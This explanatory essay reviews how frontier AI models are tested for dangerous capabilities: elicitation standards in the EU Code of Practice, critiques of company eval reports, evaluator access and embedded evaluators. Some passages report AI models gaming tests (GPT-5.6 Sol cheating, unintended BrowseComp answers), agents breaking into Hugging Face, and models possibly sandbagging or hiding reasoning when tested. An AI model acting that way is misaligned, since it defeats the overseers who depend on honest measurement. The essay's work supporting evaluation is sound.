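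The Code's rules closely resemble METR's guidelines. Under both, evaluators should fix bugs and refusals that lower scores, add a safety margin, keep training and test data apart, and read the records of runs. METR thought a small team could finish an evaluation in about a month, which is close to the Code's 20 business days. But the European Commission's elicitation rules and glossary don't name METR, Naptime or any other test. Legal texts seldom cite their sources, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the drafters used METR's work. The drafters received comments for nine months from companies, civil society and independent experts, any of whom could have introduced METR's ideas.

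Company policies probably influenced the law too. GovAI writes that the policies served as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Code requires each signatory to have a safety framework with capability levels and matching protections, much like Anthropic's early policy. Governments also influenced company policies, since Anthropic also credits policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US, and cites voluntary commitments that companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024.

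The Code, published in July 2025, directed companies to adapt the computation available during a test. Eight months later, the AI Security Institute reported how much newer models gain from larger token budgets. Because the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, that finding raised the standard without any change to the text. A hacking test that stopped at 2 million tokens might have been defensible when the Commission published the Code, but would be much harder to defend now.

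## 2025 to 2026: how well published evaluations meet the standard

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined the dangerous capability evaluations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a month before the European Commission published its Code. Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that the companies under-elicited their models and shared too little for outsiders to tell how badly. But his main complaint was that they rarely explained why their results meant a model was safe.

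### Scores without an explanation

OpenAI judged that its model o3 could not yet give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to Stein-Perlman, o3 was close to the maximum useful score on one of the four tests OpenAI reported and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed this judgment. It also said its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind's models had hacking scores low enough to seem reassuring, but the company didn't say what scores would be concerning either.

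Better elicitation would make a score more accurate, but that doesn't settle whether the model is safe if nobody knows which score would count as dangerous.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives more thresholds, which makes the complaint easier to check. On a long virology task, a score below 50% would have helped rule out a dangerous level of ability, and one above 80% would have suggested it. The model scored 69.7%. On 33 questions about biological weapons, the threshold was to match or beat experts on more than 80%. The model beat them on 17, just over half, so it stayed below the threshold. Stein-Perlman called the threshold for this kind of test absurd when Anthropic used it for Claude 4.

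Anthropic justified its overall conclusion by reporting that nobody using the model in its trials produced a convincing plan without critical mistakes. But it didn't explain in the card how much weight it gave each test. Anthropic says it withholds some biology thresholds and results because they are sensitive, and shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. That is a reasonable defence of the secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on those partners.

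### 0.21 or 0.51 on RE-Bench

Stein-Perlman's most striking example of poor elicitation concerns a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. He reports that Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from its predecessor, while METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor. On those figures, METR's methods added 0.30 to the predecessor's score, ten times the 0.03 Anthropic gained by switching to the new model.

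Anthropic ran modified versions of four RE-Bench tasks. On a scale where 0 is the score of the starting solution given to the model and 1 is the score of an expert's solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.2386. Anthropic describes the improvement over the older model as within the noise, so the tenfold difference between their scores means little. It also warns that differences in its infrastructure make its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's, and says it hoped to reduce those differences later.

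Anthropic doesn't say what those differences were, or how many attempts and tokens it allowed. Stein-Perlman doesn't give METR's settings either. These settings could matter a great deal, because METR's researchers have found that RE-Bench scores keep rising as the tester takes the best of more attempts. Extra attempts are part of elicitation, but a modified task or a slower machine is not. The gap of 0.30 may be partly or mostly due to elicitation, but the published information doesn't show how much.

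Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but said there might be a good reason and the company should explain. No company replied in the discussion under his essay. The AI research sections of Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 have headings for other tests but none for RE-Bench, which suggests that the company dropped the test instead of making its scores comparable.

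### One attempt or ten

Stein-Perlman also objected that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models a single attempt at AI research tasks. Google DeepMind had done the same and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

Anthropic's averages are not enough to determine how allowing ten attempts per task would have affected its conclusions. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20 times on 42 hard software tasks, and an average run solved 9.65 of them, or 23%, below the threshold of 50%. If the model solved much the same tasks every time, ten attempts would hardly have raised the score, but if it had a 23% chance on every task, ten attempts would have solved about 93% of them.

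Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could do this work reliably, which an average of single attempts can measure. But according to Stein-Perlman, the company had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time is probably easy to improve. Publishing both figures would have let readers apply either standard.

### What the reports disclose

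The table compares what two developers' models went through in four evaluations, two by Anthropic and two by METR.

| Evaluation | Harness | Effort allowed | Model version | Review of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RE-Bench tasks | Various tools, with prompts revised after failures | Not stated | Not stated | Failures studied to improve prompts |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hacking | Linux machine with security tools | Up to 30 attempts; no token budget stated | Released and helpful-only versions | Some solutions checked in one group of tasks |
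| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software and research | METR's own, compared with two others | 32 million tokens per attempt | An earlier version used for reviewing failures | Many failures read by hand; 385 runs checked for cheating |
| METR (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol on software | Simple ReAct loop | Not stated | Final version and one without safeguards | Results given under three rules for cheating |

Anthropic disclosed much more about the hacking tests than about the RE-Bench tasks in the same card, so a single grade for a company's elicitation would hide such differences. The most common omission is the token budget, without which a reader can't tell whether a hacking score had stopped rising with more tokens. Anthropic's sections on AI research and hacking also don't describe any training on the tasks themselves, which would have given stronger evidence of the limit of what the model can do.

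METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, comes closest to showing whether more effort would have helped. METR published scores across a range of token budgets and found only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens. It then tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which gave a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness. The two harnesses ran on somewhat different tasks, but the result gave METR no reason to think its own harness was a poor choice.

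METR also found seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had looked only for tasks the model had failed for unfair reasons.

System cards from 2026 disclose some details that earlier ones often left out. In March, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a correction to the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. A better detector had flagged nine more cases in which the model reached an answer in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%, and published both scores side by side.

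OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that the comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores at launch. Without this warning, a reader who compares the card with an older model's original card could mistake an update to that model for a change in the test.

But newer cards aren't always easier to use. The AI research section of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 card has a heading for the test environment and elicitation. The same section of the Sonnet 4.6 card doesn't, so readers have to look for that information under individual tests or elsewhere.

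Outside review can fill some of these gaps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were not close to automating AI research. METR questioned Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey because METR's own research had shown that people answer similar surveys inaccurately. It also thought the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. The review took into account changes METR expected Anthropic to make, so the criticism apparently had some effect.

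### What an outside evaluator needs

An outside team can only test a model as well as its access allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the team can do with the model, what it knows about the model, and how long it has to test it.

They sort model access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the output, though the developer may also provide a helpful-only version, switch off safety filters or show the model's raw reasoning. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data and some view of the model's internal state. With white-box access, evaluators can fully inspect and change that state and design their own training methods.

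Each addition helps test a different explanation for a low score. A helpful-only version shows whether refusals caused it. Visible reasoning can show whether the model misunderstood the task, gave up or failed on purpose. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting does not. Grey-box access can also include the model's probability for each possible next token, so an evaluator can estimate how likely a rare answer is without sampling thousands of times.

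Information about the model is just as useful. An evaluator who knows which tools and settings the developer uses can copy a good harness instead of guessing. The developer's results, methods and transcripts let the evaluator look for contradictions.

The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to adapt their tests, build a suitable harness or rerun failures. These steps corrected low scores in earlier studies, so a short evaluation is more likely to miss an ability than to exaggerate one.

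More access also has drawbacks. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways to get round safeguards. If testing takes a long time, it may delay the release, or the developer may release a different version from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting accounts and logging what evaluators do.

They match their levels to three standards of access in the Code. Black-box access with minimal information is current best practice, grey-box access with substantial information is the state of the art, and white-box access with comprehensive information goes beyond the state of the art. On their reading, any of these may count as appropriate. A company could therefore satisfy the Code's rule on access while preventing outsiders from fine-tuning the model, which is one of the elicitation methods the Code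 lists.

By this classification, METR still had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR lists access to the final model, the raw reasoning, and a version without safeguards, all through an interface run by OpenAI. It does not list fine-tuning. METR also received OpenAI's guide to setting up the Codex harness, which may have saved time that evaluators once spent working out how to call a model's tools.

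### OpenAI's answers to METR

Some explanations for a low score are visible only to the model's developer. The developer might have a much better harness that it hasn't shared, or might have trained the model in a way that hides an ability. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI about such possibilities in an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

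METR redacted the exact wording of the GPT-5 checklist and some details. Sato, commenting on METR's behalf, wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances. The ones that bear most directly on elicitation were that:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities;
- it had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically;
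- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Their wording also allows for under-elicitation, because OpenAI could have withheld a tool that improved performance moderately, and it could not share a technique that nobody there had tried. Still, a specific written assurance is better than none, because OpenAI would find a false assurance harder to explain later than silence.

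The checklist led to a broader exchange of information. By June 2026, OpenAI was updating its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. METR relied on outside information even more in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated so often that METR had no robust measurement of its own. METR based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend and partly on scores that OpenAI had shared.

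METR also says it had little formal independence, because OpenAI had to approve the report and could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need this access because tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during development, too early for a test of the final version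 to catch the problem.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a second post from Apollo Research, proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish what they find. This approach would work well for assurances like those OpenAI gave METR. An evaluator with an employee's access could ask the company's engineers which harness works best and look at its unpublished results.

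Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

Accenture's independence is open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments,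 though companies give it access and free tokens.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a separate White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

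Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Before it signed the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, evaluators will learn less about a company's best elicitation methods if its staff are afraid to discuss them.

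These arrangements are voluntary and mostly concern models that might escape human control. They may improve elicitation in that area without improving it much in tests of hacking or biology.

### Can testing rule out a capability?

Even an evaluator with full access would face Barnett and Thiergart's objection that no evaluation can establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. They add that a model may learn during the task. If it is partly competent at each step of an attack, it might pick up the missing skills from what it reads along the way. Fine-tuning can't establish an upper bound on superhuman abilities, because nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

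The objection is correct about certainty. But a developer usually has to decide how likely a danger is, and a failed test can still change that estimate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out some attack, and that a thorough test would reveal the ability nine times in ten if it existed. After a failed test, the chance is

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8)

or about 2%. If a careless test would reveal the ability only three times in ten, the chance after a failure is still about 15%. Trials on password-locked models can help estimate how often a method finds a hidden ability.

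METR offers another reply, based on its finding that agents usually do worse in messy real-world conditions than on software benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in practice. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay defended Anthropic's high thresholds in a similar way, arguing that tests don't require the long-term memory that real work does.

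This reply is more convincing for tests of running a business than for tests of hacking, because a model that finds a flaw in a hacking test can sometimes find one in real software too. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that real conditions may allow approaches the testers never tried.

Their objection is strongest when a model might act on its own, with no human attacker for testers to match. Redwood Research argues that current tests of whether models can act covertly are weak because the models probably know they are being tested, may be under-elicited and could deliberately do badly. Giving the models more attempts and tokens would not fix that weakness.

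### Can testers try too hard?

The opposite objection is that extreme effort measures something no realistic person could achieve. For example, METR calculated the score of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The time horizon rose to about ten hours, but only because METR chose the luckiest result on every task after seeing them all. METR doesn't think anyone could build an agent that came close with one attempt per task. It used the figure to check how high its tests could measure, which is sensible, but the figure would be a poor estimate of danger.

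Anthropic made a similar argument about a real harness. Using Incalmo, a harness that handles the low-level details of an attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole all the target data in two of three simulated networks, with five attempts at each. Anthropic did not treat this as a sign of immediate harm, because the harness didn't yet work outside those scenarios. That was a fair judgement about attackers at the time, but a weaker reason for confidence about the following year, since someone might extend the harness without changing the model.

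Barnett and Thiergart accept part of the objection. If a model is no better than a skilled human, a well-funded attacker may find it easier to do the work directly than to spend months improving the model. They expect this to change once a model can do something new, or can automate attacks so cheaply that improving it is worth the effort. They also think future models may depend less on a harness, which would reduce the skill needed to get the same results.

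What counts as extreme also changes with prices. By 2026, a run of 50 million tokens cost the AI Security Institute only about $10 on average. Testers can deal with much of the disagreement by publishing what each result cost, including the result from the most favourable set-up they could find.

An evaluation needs more elicitation effort when its result is close to a threshold. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting cheating as success raised this to 3 hours 50 minutes, and an aggressive forecast of the next six months of progress reached 13 hours 25 minutes. METR considered even 20 hours too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying, so no plausible fault in its harness would have changed the conclusion.

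The margin was much smaller on one of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which required the model to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic had set the threshold at success in 20% of trials, and the model succeeded in four of 30. Two more successes would have reached the threshold, so a slightly better prompt could have changed the result.
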